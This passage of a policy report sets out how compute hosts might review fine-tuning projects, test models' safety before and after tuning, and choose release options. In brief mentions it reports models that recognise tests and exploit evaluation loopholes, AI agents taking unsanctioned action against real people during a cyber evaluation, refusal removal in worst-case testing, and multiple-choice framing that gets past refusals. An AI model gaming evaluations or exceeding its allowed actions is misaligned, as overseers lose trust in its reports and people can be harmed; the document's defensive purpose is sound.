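The first question is hard to answer for models of proteins or genomes, because general rankings of AI models do not cover them. Filtering applications by keyword would not help much. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that such filters are badly suited to biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do, and proposes three levels of checks on users instead.

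The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, has a more detailed scheme. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes four levels of risk. At each level, the checks depend on whether a user gets the full model or only sends requests to a copy that someone else runs.

| Risk | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted copy |
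|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Trained on varied sequences from across life, with no laboratory validation | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identified users with a reason to need it | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
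| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on variants | Identified users with a specific project that requires it | Identified users with a reason to need it |

Three features can raise a tool's level: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and good performance across many kinds of organism. A host could send level 3 and 4 projects to full review, and give level 2 projects a short review if the team plans to publish the weights.

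The checks on users become stricter at each level. At level 2, an institutional email address may be enough. At level 3, the provider might also video call the user and look for their publications, and at level 4 it would examine grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the project. The operators of a public cluster have already done much of this for their own users, but they haven't checked the outsiders who will receive a team's model.

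The framework is based on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop, but it has no results yet. Carter and Butchello found that organisations had often judged their own tools' risks ad hoc and with little guidance. They also warn that legitimacy checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions and disadvantage newer organisations, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person, rather than an automatic check, to make these decisions. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is planning managed access for its own AI system and intends to define clear, objective criteria in advance.

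### Six applications

The six applications below are invented, but each is typical of something a host might receive.

| Application | Base model | Change | Recipients | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom exercise | Low | Low | Low | Low | Form |
| Minority language | Low | Low | High | Low | Form |
| Continued pretraining with a million GPU-hours | Middle | Low | High | High | Full review |
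| Virology assistant | High | High | Middle | Low | Full review |
| Model that repairs software flaws | High | High | High | Low | Full review |
| Deliberately misbehaving models | Low | High | Low | Low | Full review, answered quickly |

In the classroom exercise, sixty students each train an adapter that makes a 1-billion-parameter model write like a favourite novelist. The lecturer fills in one form for the whole class and deletes the adapters at the end of term. If the lecturer wanted the students to remove the model's refusals, the second answer on the form would become "high" and the course would need approval. Reviewers might reasonably suggest that the lecturer demonstrate the effect once instead of teaching all sixty students to do it.

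The language team wants to improve an 8-billion-parameter model's Welsh and publish the weights. The project needs no review, because many better models are already available to anyone who wants to cause harm, but the team does need to check the model's refusals in Welsh and English before release. If the team used Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, the project would get a short review, because an accidental loss of refusals would matter more in one of the strongest open models, and evidence suggests that very large models are more prone to emergent misalignment. The reviewer might only ask for extra tests and approve the project the same afternoon.

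With a million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, a project could train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 3.4 trillion tokens, twenty times as much text as the Finnish Poro 2 project used. A consortium might want to do this to improve the model in all the languages of southern Europe. That aim is not hazardous, but after so much training, tests of the original model are weak evidence about the new one.

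The usual spot check would also fail. If the collection contained 305 million tokens of hazardous biology, the amount used in the fine-tuning test described earlier, that would be about 0.009% of the text. A reviewer who read 100 random documents would have roughly a 1% chance of finding any of it. Reviewers should therefore examine the list of sources and the filters the team applied to them, and ask for tests at several points during training.

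The virology institute wants an assistant that helps its forty staff plan experiments and interpret results. It would use 2,000 GPU-hours to fine-tune one of the strongest open models on published papers and its own laboratory records. The host would run the model so that nobody needed a copy of the weights. GovAI's proposal would count this as a small project. Under the rules described here, it gets a full review with a biosecurity specialist, because the assistant could help with dangerous experiments as well as useful ones.

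The reviewers might ask whether a weaker model that looks up papers would be enough, and whether the team could leave out records about what makes viruses spread more easily. They could then approve a narrower assistant for named users. By analogy with NTI's highest level, each user of the hosted model would need a reason for access, which the institute's own staff could easily show.

The software team wants to tune GLM-5.3 to find and repair flaws in open-source programs, then publish the weights for volunteer maintainers. The purpose is very good, but a model has to recognise a flaw before it can repair it, and GLM-5.3 has already turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. The reviewers could approve the training on the condition that the team initially releases the model only to maintainers. Alternatively, the team could train the model only to write repairs for flaws that someone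 else has located. This would lower the change's rating from "high" to "middle", so the project would need only a short review.

The last team trains 8-billion-parameter models to deceive users so that it can compare ways of detecting deception. The team needs approval because its second answer is "high", but the models are weak, will stay on the cluster and have an agreed deletion date. The reviewers should therefore be able to answer within a few days, even though this project has the most alarming title. The team would have to ask again if it later wanted to repeat the work on one of the largest open models.

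### What an ethics review achieved at Stanford

Stanford University has run a similar process for AI research since about 2020. Its Ethics and Society Review covers harm to society, which the committees that protect human research subjects generally do not consider. Researchers who want a grant from the university's institute for human-centred AI must write a page or more on their project's risks and how they will reduce them. At least two academics from different fields read this statement, and the institute does not release the money until the review is complete.

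Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* on the first 41 proposals. The panel asked for a response from all six large projects and ten (29%) of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported every project. In 26 of the 35 small ones, panellists raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned.

In a survey of researchers, 58% of respondents felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. But only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change they had made. One had reorganised a study of buildings around the privacy of the people inside.

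These results suggest that researchers will tolerate an early, short review and sometimes improve their plans because of it. They do not show that the review prevented any harm. The people who designed the process also evaluated it, there was no comparison group, and a third of the project leaders did not answer the survey. Some participants said they had applied partly because of the review, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than most researchers.

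The panel also dealt mainly with other problems. It raised dual use, the possibility that someone could use the work to do harm, in eight of the 35 small projects, and harm to particular social groups in 11. In one proposal for analysing satellite images, the researchers argued that authoritarian states could already collect the data they needed for surveillance. The panel noted that this was an assumption but let the project go ahead without a reply. A host that wanted evidence of marginal risk would have to require a reply before approving the project.

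The review has lasted, which counts in its favour. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still requires it and lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria.

### Dual-use review in the life sciences

Biologists have much more experience deciding whether research is too dangerous, though not all of it is encouraging. The United States introduced rules on dual-use research in 2012 and added to them in 2014, 2017 and 2024. A federal panel was supposed to examine the most worrying experiments on enhanced pathogens. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the panel reviewed only a handful and allowed almost all of them. The magazine also reports that the panel never saw the coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that an American agency had funded.

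If that account is right, the main failure came before the panel met. Even a good panel cannot stop a project that nobody refers to it, so a host should worry at least as much about the form as about the quality of its reviewers.

In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced all the earlier rules. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a biological agent properties such as easier spread or resistance to treatment and could have serious consequences for society. Research that might have such a result needs two reviews. A local body with at least five expert members helps the researcher assess the risks and benefits, and then an independent federal body makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.

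The policy also addresses projects that nobody refers for review. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls under the definitions, and the federal body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A host could do the same with its forms. Suppose 200 projects have passed without review and five of them should have been reviewed. A random check of 10% of the projects would have a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five, and a check of 25% would have a 77% chance.

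The new system is not yet fully in place. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the federal body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Whether they met those deadlines is unclear. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their local bodies. Existing suspensions continue in the meantime. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, 40 projects are paused, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

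Some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the vague wording of the new US policy on risky pathogen research will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). In the Huxiu report, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, says the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general. A host can avoid some of these problems by publishing worked examples with its definitions and by letting existing projects continue until its reviewers are ready to assess them.

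A cluster cannot rely on the policy to sort its applications. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology. The virology assistant could therefore go ahead without any federal review, as long as nobody proposed to make what it designed. The new local bodies could still help American hosts, because their members have the biology expertise that a computing centre lacks.

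### Staff and deadlines

The amount of work depends mostly on how many projects need a review after the first sorting. A host might have 300 tuning projects a year, of which 240 need only a form, 45 need a short review and 15 need a full one. If staff spend ten minutes on each form, three hours on each short review and 20 hours on each full review, the work takes 475 hours. Checking a tenth of the form-only projects for three hours each adds 72 hours, bringing the total to 547, or about a third of one full-time job. Giving all 300 projects a full review would take 6,000 hours, or nearly four full-time jobs.

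These times are guesses, but experience elsewhere supports sorting first. Bernstein and colleagues thought that a first look by staff or junior researchers could halve the number of proposals their academics had to read. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant* describes a staged process in the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme. Applicants completed a checklist, and for one major group of grants, staff decided which apparently unproblematic proposals needed screening. Two or more outside experts did the screening, and only serious or complex cases received a deeper assessment.

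A host can save more time by waiting to review projects until it knows which ones will get an allocation. Stanford's panel originally saw only the proposals that the institute wanted to fund. In 2026, 272 teams applied for the institute's seed grants and 29 received one, according to Stanford HAI (2026). If the panel still works this way, it avoided reading around 240 proposals. But a team then learns of a serious objection late, so the form should at least include the four questions and let teams work out their own result before they apply.

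Speed matters more on a cluster than in a biology laboratory. Ninety days would be a long wait for a researcher whose allocation may last only a year, and by then a better base model might be available. A host that promises an answer in ten working days should decide what happens if it misses the deadline. If a short review is late, the host could approve the project automatically. If a full review is late, the director could decide instead, since automatic approval would reward a team for submitting a hazardous project when the reviewers were busy.

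Hosts may find it harder to recruit reviewers than to pay them. Carter and Butchello cite earlier studies that found a related problem among academic developers, some of whom lack the funding, staff or expertise to keep checking users. Small hosts could share a review panel, as several universities might share a computing cluster.

### Inconsistent reviewers and box-ticking

Reasonable reviewers can disagree about the same project. At Stanford, panellists differed on how forcefully they should object or recommend rejection, and at least one wanted to veto several projects that the panel eventually supported. Bernstein and colleagues had some evidence that different reviewers would be similarly concerned about a project, but had not studied whether those reviewers would raise the same problems.

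A host can measure how consistently its reviewers sort applications with little effort. Both reviewers should write down their decisions before discussing them, and the host should record how often they agree. Once or twice a year, it can give them an old application with the names removed and see whether they reach the same result. If they often disagree, the definitions probably need better examples. A third reviewer can settle individual disputes. Stanford gives new panellists past proposals and the responses to them, and a host could do the same once it has enough cases.

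Another problem with the form is that people learn which answers get them through. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. One of the Stanford interviewees, who had answered several rounds of questions, felt that the last was "busy work" that would not change the research.

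Better questions help a little. Researchers at Stanford initially tended to name a risk and then explain why it was unlikely, so the panel began asking what they would do about the risk. A host could ask a team what result in its safety tests would make it withhold the model. This question is harder to answer with a stock phrase than "Does your project pose any risks?", and the answer gives the host something to check later.

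Dawson and colleagues propose a second review after the research is finished. On a cluster, this could be a short comparison of the declaration with the tuned model, its test results and the people who received it. Many hosts already ask for a final report, so they would need to add only a few questions, which the team would have to answer before publishing the weights. The host would also learn which of its predictions were wrong. If language projects repeatedly weakened their models' refusals more than expected, or short reviews never found anything, the host could change the rule the following year.

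## Testing the model before and after fine-tuning

If a fine-tuned model answers 11% of harmful requests, the project may have made it less safe, or the base model may have been just as bad. The team can tell which only if it also tested the base model. For most projects, testing both models takes very little computing but some staff time.

### The procedure

Before training starts, the team runs a fixed set of tests on the base model and saves the answers as well as the scores. It also records the exact version of the model, the test software and the settings used to generate answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* cites work by Fraser and colleagues, who found that minor changes could substantially alter safety results. One such change was to the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. If the team changes the temperature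 between its two rounds of testing, it cannot tell how much of the difference in results came from training.

After training, the team runs the same tests with the same settings on the version of the model it plans to share. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists merging and quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory) among the changes that can impair a model's safety, so tests of the full model may miss problems in a compressed copy.

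Safety also varies with the stage of training. The Canadian study *Safety Measurements* tuned four small models on harmless data and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then improved. Emergent misalignment seems to behave differently, since stopping early usually avoided it. A team therefore cannot assume that an earlier or later checkpoint is safer than the one it tested.

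The team then compares the two sets of results, reads the answers that changed and looks for the cause. An increase in harmful answers could come from the training data or from a mistake in the test set-up. The team checks an unexpected drop just as carefully, because the model may be giving fewer harmful answers only because it can no longer write sensible ones.

Tse and colleagues recommend testing the affected parts again after any material change in the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. On a cluster, a material change would include a new source of data or an added round of reinforcement learning, but not a few more documents of the same kind. Connecting the model to a search engine also calls for a new test, even though the weights stay the same, because the model may now find hazardous information that it never learned.

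### Behaviour tests and dangerous-capability evaluations

Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do. They check whether it refuses harmful requests, whether it also refuses harmless ones (over-refusal), and whether it misbehaves in other ways, such as deceiving users. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can give significant help with serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, even if it would normally refuse.

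Most projects that share a model need only behaviour tests. The table shows a reasonable minimum.

| Project | Behaviour tests | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak base model, harmless subject, model stays in the team | Optional | None |
| Weak base model, harmless subject, model shared | Refusals and over-refusal in every language it will serve | None |
| One of the strongest base models, harmless subject, model shared | The same, plus conduct on topics unrelated to the training | Short comparison with the base model |
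| Neighbouring subject, such as medicine | General tests and tests specific to the subject | Short knowledge test if the data may include hazardous material |
| Very large continued pretraining | General tests at several points in training | Before, during and after training |
| New skills in virology or hacking | General tests and tests specific to the subject | Full evaluation by specialists |

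Tse and colleagues also support lighter testing for weaker models. They would reserve the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for models that surpass the best closed ones, and accept a simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier.

A model fine-tuned for a particular field needs safety tests for that field, because it may refuse to explain how to build a bomb and still give unethical medical advice. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* tested fine-tuned models for general safety and safety in their own field, and checked that they could still perform their specialised tasks.

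The subject of the training is a poor guide to how it will affect a model's safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. Safety improved consistently in the UltraMedical models and got worse in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. In MedGemma, the effect depended on the model's size. The paper argues that developers of medical models should have to test them for safety, which seems right because these differences would have been hard to predict.

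### Tests that still discriminate

Nearly all new models refuse the standard harmful requests, so older safety tests no longer distinguish between them. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives results for nine open and closed models on three tests, where higher scores are better.

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (plainly harmful requests) | 98.0% | 99.8% |
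| FORTRESS Adversarial (harmful requests designed to get past refusals) | 36.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.0%, Claude Fable 5 |
| FORTRESS Benign (harmless requests on similar subjects) | 55.1%, Claude Fable 5 | 98.5%, DeepSeek V4 Pro |

StrongREJECT is nearly useless for ranking these models, but it can still detect damage from fine-tuning. TamperBench's harm scores, which come from StrongREJECT, varied widely between kinds of training. FORTRESS is useful for both ranking models and detecting damage. The best model on each half of FORTRESS is the worst on the other, so a team that reported only one half could make either model look excellent. XSTest is another option for measuring over-refusal, with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful prompts.

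A team should use at least two safety tests and choose them before it sees any results. Hossain and colleagues found only moderate correlations, of 0.54 to 0.71, between changes in StrongREJECT scores and changes in scores on three other tests. The Canadian researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on school mathematics, and it gave fewer harmful answers than the original on one set of prompts and more on another. A team that chose one test after seeing these results could have reported either an improvement or a decline in safety.

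The best cyber tests still separate models clearly. In the joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models averaged 28.5 (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). The later steps are harder, so Kimi K3 was further behind than the step numbers suggest. Commey notes that AISI has only a handful of such simulations and so considers them weaker evidence than its 70 short tasks.

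Biology is harder to test. In April 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 exceeded all expert human scores on its tests of written knowledge. Such tests can still show whether fine-tuning has taught biology to a weaker model, but they are less useful for judging how dangerous the strongest models are. GPT-5.5 also did well on SecureBio's tests in which the model carries out tasks, though those results were less conclusive.

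Even a high score may mean little for models of DNA or proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that simple features, such as the length of a sequence or the proportions of its chemical letters, are enough to solve some benchmarks. A team can check by running a basic statistical program on the same test. If the program does nearly as well as the model, the test is not measuring much biological skill.

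Teams do not need to write their own test software. AISI publishes Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, and Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests. TamperBench is also public, and teams can use its safety and ability tests without running its attacks. Hossain and colleagues measured general ability with a sample of 560 questions from MMLU-Pro. When that score fell by at least 10%, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions also fell by at least that much in 79% to 89% of cases. A drop on a short test of general ability is therefore a fairly good warning of wider damage.

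### A worked example in Welsh

Suppose the team improving an 8-billion-parameter model's Welsh tests it with 400 harmful requests in Welsh before and after fine-tuning. The base model complies with 8 of them (2%) and the tuned model with 44 (11%). These figures are invented, but a change of this size is plausible.

The increase is 9 percentage points. To find out how much of it could be chance, the team first calculates the standard error:

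standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.02 and 0.11, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts, both 400. The standard error is about 0.017, or 1.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured difference, from about 5.6 to 12.4 points. The whole interval is well above zero, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

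The formula treats the two sets of prompts as separate samples. If the team gave both models the same 400 prompts, it can get a more precise answer by looking at which prompts the models responded to differently. Suppose both models complied with 6 prompts, only the base model complied with another 2, and only the tuned model complied with another 38. The interval then narrows to about 6.0 to 12.0 points.

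Detecting smaller changes takes more prompts. If the rate had doubled from 2% to 4%, the first formula would have given an interval from about −0.4 to 4.4 points, which includes zero. The team could have concluded only that 400 prompts were too few to tell whether the model had changed, not that it was unchanged.

These intervals account for chance but not for mistakes by the judge, the AI model that labels the answers. Someone who speaks Welsh should read all 52 answers that the judge marked as harmful, plus a random sample of the others. If 12 of the 44 marked answers from the tuned model turned out to be harmless, its rate would fall to 8% and the increase to 6 points, with an interval from about 3 to 9, so the model would still be less safe than before tuning.

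Nonsense answers are a common source of such mistakes. The Canadian researchers trained models on multiple-choice science questions, and some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter. The judge labelled many of these answers unsafe. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, but much of the increase probably came from the model losing its ability to write normal answers.

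The researchers recommend measuring how coherent the answers are alongside the safety scores. They also suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format the model was trained for, both to get readable answers and because the format can affect whether a model refuses. They cite work showing that harmful requests written as multiple-choice questions can get past refusals.

### Why the team must test in Welsh

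If the Welsh team had tested only in English, it might have seen compliance rise from 2% to 3%. With 400 prompts, the confidence interval for that change would run from about −1.2 to 3.2 points, and the team could easily have concluded that fine-tuning had not made the model less safe.

A model's safety can get worse in one language and not another because most safety training uses widely spoken languages. Its refusals may carry over only partly to a language it has just learned. The Welsh training also rewards fluent, helpful answers in Welsh, so any loss of safety may be greatest in that language.

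The low starting rate may also be misleading. If the base model barely understood Welsh, it may have failed to help with harmful requests because it could not follow them. After training, it could understand and answer more of them. To check, the team can give both models harmless Welsh questions of similar difficulty. If the base model could not answer those either, its 2% rate reflected poor Welsh more than good safeguards. The tuned model would be just as much of a problem, but the team would need to add refusals in Welsh, since there were few to preserve.

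A machine translation may turn a dangerous request into a harmless or meaningless one, so a fluent speaker should check the prompts. The judge may also make mistakes in Welsh. The team can have Welsh speakers label 100 answers and measure how often the judge's labels match theirs, or translate the answers into English before judging them. Thinking Machines Lab tested its Inkling models in 17 languages, pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar. The same pairing would help here because it would reveal a judge or translator that could not tell the two apart.

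### What a perfect score proves

If the team fixes the problem and the new version refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5%, chance of refusing all 300. Dividing three by the number of requests gives approximately the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with no failures. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 requests with no failures.

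Even then, the result applies only to requests like the ones in the test. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* describes its figures as lower bounds, because it asked each question once and did not try again after a refusal. It asked each question in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and as a supposed researcher. A host could use the same three versions with little effort, and have someone follow up on a few dozen refusals as an ordinary persistent user would.

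*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* asks how to tell when releasing weights is too risky if evaluations are better at revealing danger than at showing that a model is safe. A 1% failure rate is tolerable for a Welsh model well behind the frontier because stronger models are already public. But no realistic number of refusals would be reassuring if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, since users can train the model to stop refusing.

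### Worst-case testing

Worst-case testing addresses this problem by measuring what a model can do once its safeguards are gone. The developer makes a private copy that no longer refuses requests, may also train it to be as capable as possible in a hazardous field, and then tests it for dangerous capabilities. Tse and colleagues consider such tests necessary before a developer releases open weights, because ordinary tests show only the minimum that a determined attacker could get from a model.

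The best-known example is OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, described earlier. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but not the resources to build an equally good model from scratch. They compared the most capable versions of gpt-oss they could make with OpenAI's o3 and, in biology, with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The o3 version used in the biology tests had no refusals either, so refusals did not skew that comparison.

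The refusals were no obstacle. OpenAI reduced the refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly zero while keeping the model's general ability.

In biology, the tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on the other three internal tests. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On separate tests run with SecureBio, it was about equal to o3 on average and three to five points ahead of a DeepSeek model with web browsing. Most of the improvement over the original gpt-oss came from no longer refusing requests and from browsing.

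In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original model had not refused any of the cyber tests, so refusals had not been hiding any ability. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising ideas. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker could try that many times on a private copy of the software, but would probably attract attention on a live network.

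None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. This was reassuring in 2025, but when every model scores zero, the test cannot show how close any of them is to succeeding.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were limited, that they had not tried restoring the hazardous documents filtered out of pretraining, and that some scores had margins of error of several points. They also acknowledged that they had not tuned the competing open models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, since the others might have improved with tuning too.

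*Open Technical Problems* found no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests like these before release. Thinking Machines Lab has since run a smaller version of them on Inkling and Inkling-Small. It trained copies to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks than existing open models did. The company also hired or invited four outside organisations to test Inkling for different problems, including sabotage and bad advice to vulnerable users. Like OpenAI, it was judging a product it wanted to release, so the outside tests add useful support.

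### University or state institute

A university with a large cluster could afford the computing for a worst-case study. At $1.75 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys about 570,000 GPU-hours, or a little over four days on all of Isambard-AI. Finding the people would be harder. OpenAI had expert machine-learning engineers and specialised biology data, and 12 biologists with doctorates took one of its tests as a human comparison.

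A worst-case test also creates the kind of model that should not be stored on a shared university machine.

Most projects have no reason to take this risk. Teaching a model Welsh, for example, adds no hazardous skill, so the worst an attacker could do with the tuned model is about the same as with the base model. If the developer or a state institute has published worst-case results for the base model, the team can cite them.

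A university can also measure how fine-tuning changes a model's ability in hazardous fields without removing the model's refusals. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless stand-in questions, such as why an ordinary laboratory procedure had failed, and the model refused often in only one of the four internal tests. The virology institute from the earlier examples could give similar questions to its base and tuned models. If the scores barely changed, a worst-case test of the tuned model would add little to a worst-case test of the base model.

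A state institute should take over the testing if the scores rise substantially and the base model is already among the strongest, or if the necessary test questions are too sensitive to share with a university. It should usually also run tests in which a capable model attacks computer networks, because even specialists find these difficult to contain. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. A university that runs even a small test of this kind should use a network with no outside connection and have someone watching who can stop the test.

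State institutes may not have time to test university models. UK AISI chose to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they were candidates for the most capable open model in cybersecurity, and few academic models will meet that standard. Before approving a hazardous project, a host should therefore find out whether an institute, or a non-profit such as SecureBio, would test the resulting model. If nobody suitable can test it, the host should ask for a narrower project.

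### What testing costs

The table gives rough estimates for four kinds of test.

| Test | GPU-hours | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh project, base and tuned models | 2 | About a week the first time, then a day or less |
| Behaviour tests on a model the size of Inkling, ten hours | 160 | A few days |
| Ten long attempts at a simulated network attack | 900 | Cyber specialists for several weeks |
| Worst-case study with OpenAI's assumed adversary budget | At least 570,000 | A team of engineers and subject experts for months |

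The Welsh estimate is based on 400 harmful and 250 harmless prompts in each of two languages, or 2,600 answers from the two models. At 500 tokens per answer and 2,000 tokens per second, one H100 would generate them in about 11 minutes. Two GPU-hours would leave plenty of time to load the models and run the judge, and would be less than a thousandth of the computing needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 48 billion tokens.

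Most of the staff time goes into translating and checking the prompts. At three minutes each, 650 prompts take about 33 hours, and reading 150 answers at two minutes each takes another five. The next Welsh project can reuse the prompts, so a host could save its users a lot of work by keeping a shared library of tests in the languages they study.

Very large models cost more mainly because they need many processors at once. Thinking Machines says the full version of Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, needs 16 H200s, while a compressed version can run on eight. Ten hours on 16 processors would cost about $280 at the price used above.

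The estimate assumes that each attempt at a simulated attack uses 100 million tokens, a figure Commey cites from AISI's cost comparison. If 16 processors together handled 5,000 tokens a second, each attempt would take about five and a half hours. Ten attempts would cost around $1,600 in computing, much less than the specialists' pay.

Testing every tuned model against every possible attack would be far too expensive. *Open Technical Problems* notes that even one standard kind of fine-tuning attack can vary in many ways, and researchers do not yet know which variations are redundant.

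### Misleading results

A model can do well on a test because it saw the questions during training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that this can make a model's biological abilities look greater than they are. Seeing the questions in training can also make refusals look more reliable than they are, if the model has learned to refuse famous test questions but not new ones. Before training, a team should search its data for the test prompts and remove any it finds. The team can also write 50 or 100 prompts of its own and keep them private. If the model does much worse on the private prompts, its score on the public test is probably inflated.

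Web browsing creates the same problem during the test. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to its hacking puzzles, and Thinking Machines scored any attempt at a programming test as zero if the model had found the solution online.

Poor testing can also make a model look less capable than it is, for example if the team gives it too little time, the wrong tools or only one attempt. A university that wants to show its model is harmless is particularly at risk of making this mistake. The team can check its set-up by running the same test on another model with a known score. If that model scores far below its published result, the team should fix the set-up before drawing conclusions about its own model.

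Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that models also exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning helps a little, because the difference in results may still be informative if both versions recognise the test equally often. But fine-tuning could change this behaviour too. Teams that use the strongest base models should include prompts that look like ordinary user requests, and check the model's written reasoning for comments about being tested.

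### Publishing the results

Other researchers need enough detail to judge a team's claims, but a full record of a safety test can include working instructions for causing harm. OpenAI published its scores and a general description of its approach but kept the fine-tuned weights private. It decided that the value of being open about the tests outweighed the risk of giving attackers ideas.

A university team can normally publish the names of its tests, the number of prompts, the rates before and after training, and the intervals. It should leave out harmful answers, the prompts that were most effective at producing them, and any settings that would help someone remove safeguards. For the Welsh model, almost everything else can be public. For a model with skills in virology or hacking, even a list of the tasks it does best could guide an attacker. The reviewers should therefore see the full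 results first and agree on a shorter public version.

Private test prompts should stay private even if they are harmless. Once they are online, future models may train on them, and the host will have to write new ones.

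## Deciding how the tuned model may be released

After testing its tuned model, a team must decide who may have it. The team can usually begin with a strict form of release and move to a more open one later, but it cannot return to a stricter one once people have downloaded the weights.

### The options, from most to least open

| Option | What it protects against | What research loses | How it fails |
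|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Nothing, once people have copies | Nothing | Anyone can alter the model and pass it on |
| Adapter only | Very little if the base model is public | Almost nothing | Anyone can attach the adapter to the base model |
| Gated release | Casual and anonymous misuse | Time spent on applications, and users who cannot prove who they are | An approved user leaks or loses a copy |
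| Hosted service | Copying and altering the weights | Studies that need the weights themselves | Users misuse the service or train another model on its answers, or the funding ends |
| Results without weights | Direct use of the model | The chance to check the model or build on it | Someone repeats the training |
| No release | Use of the model and of the method | Nearly everything | A forgotten checkpoint leaks, or another team does the same work |

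Most tuned models belong in the first row. For example, gating access to an 8-billion-parameter Welsh model that has passed its tests would inconvenience Welsh speakers without protecting anyone. The other options are for the few projects that needed a full review and any project with a worrying test result.

A gated release depends on every recipient keeping the weights secure. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking or losing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% with 50 recipients and 87% with 200. Gating therefore works best for small groups, or for models that other open models will soon match. It also gives the team a list of people to contact if something goes wrong.

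Publishing results without the weights gives less protection when the training is easy to repeat. If the data are public and the training cost a few hundred dollars, a detailed paper is almost as useful to an attacker as the model. Withholding the weights protects much more if the model was trained on laboratory records that nobody else has.

### Why an adapter protects little

Reviewers should treat an adapter for a public base model exactly as they would treat the full weights, because anyone who has the base model can attach the adapter in minutes.

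People may also be able to attach the adapter to other versions of the same base model, much as the Estonian team did with Meta's chat vector. The releasing team's safety tests would not cover those combinations.

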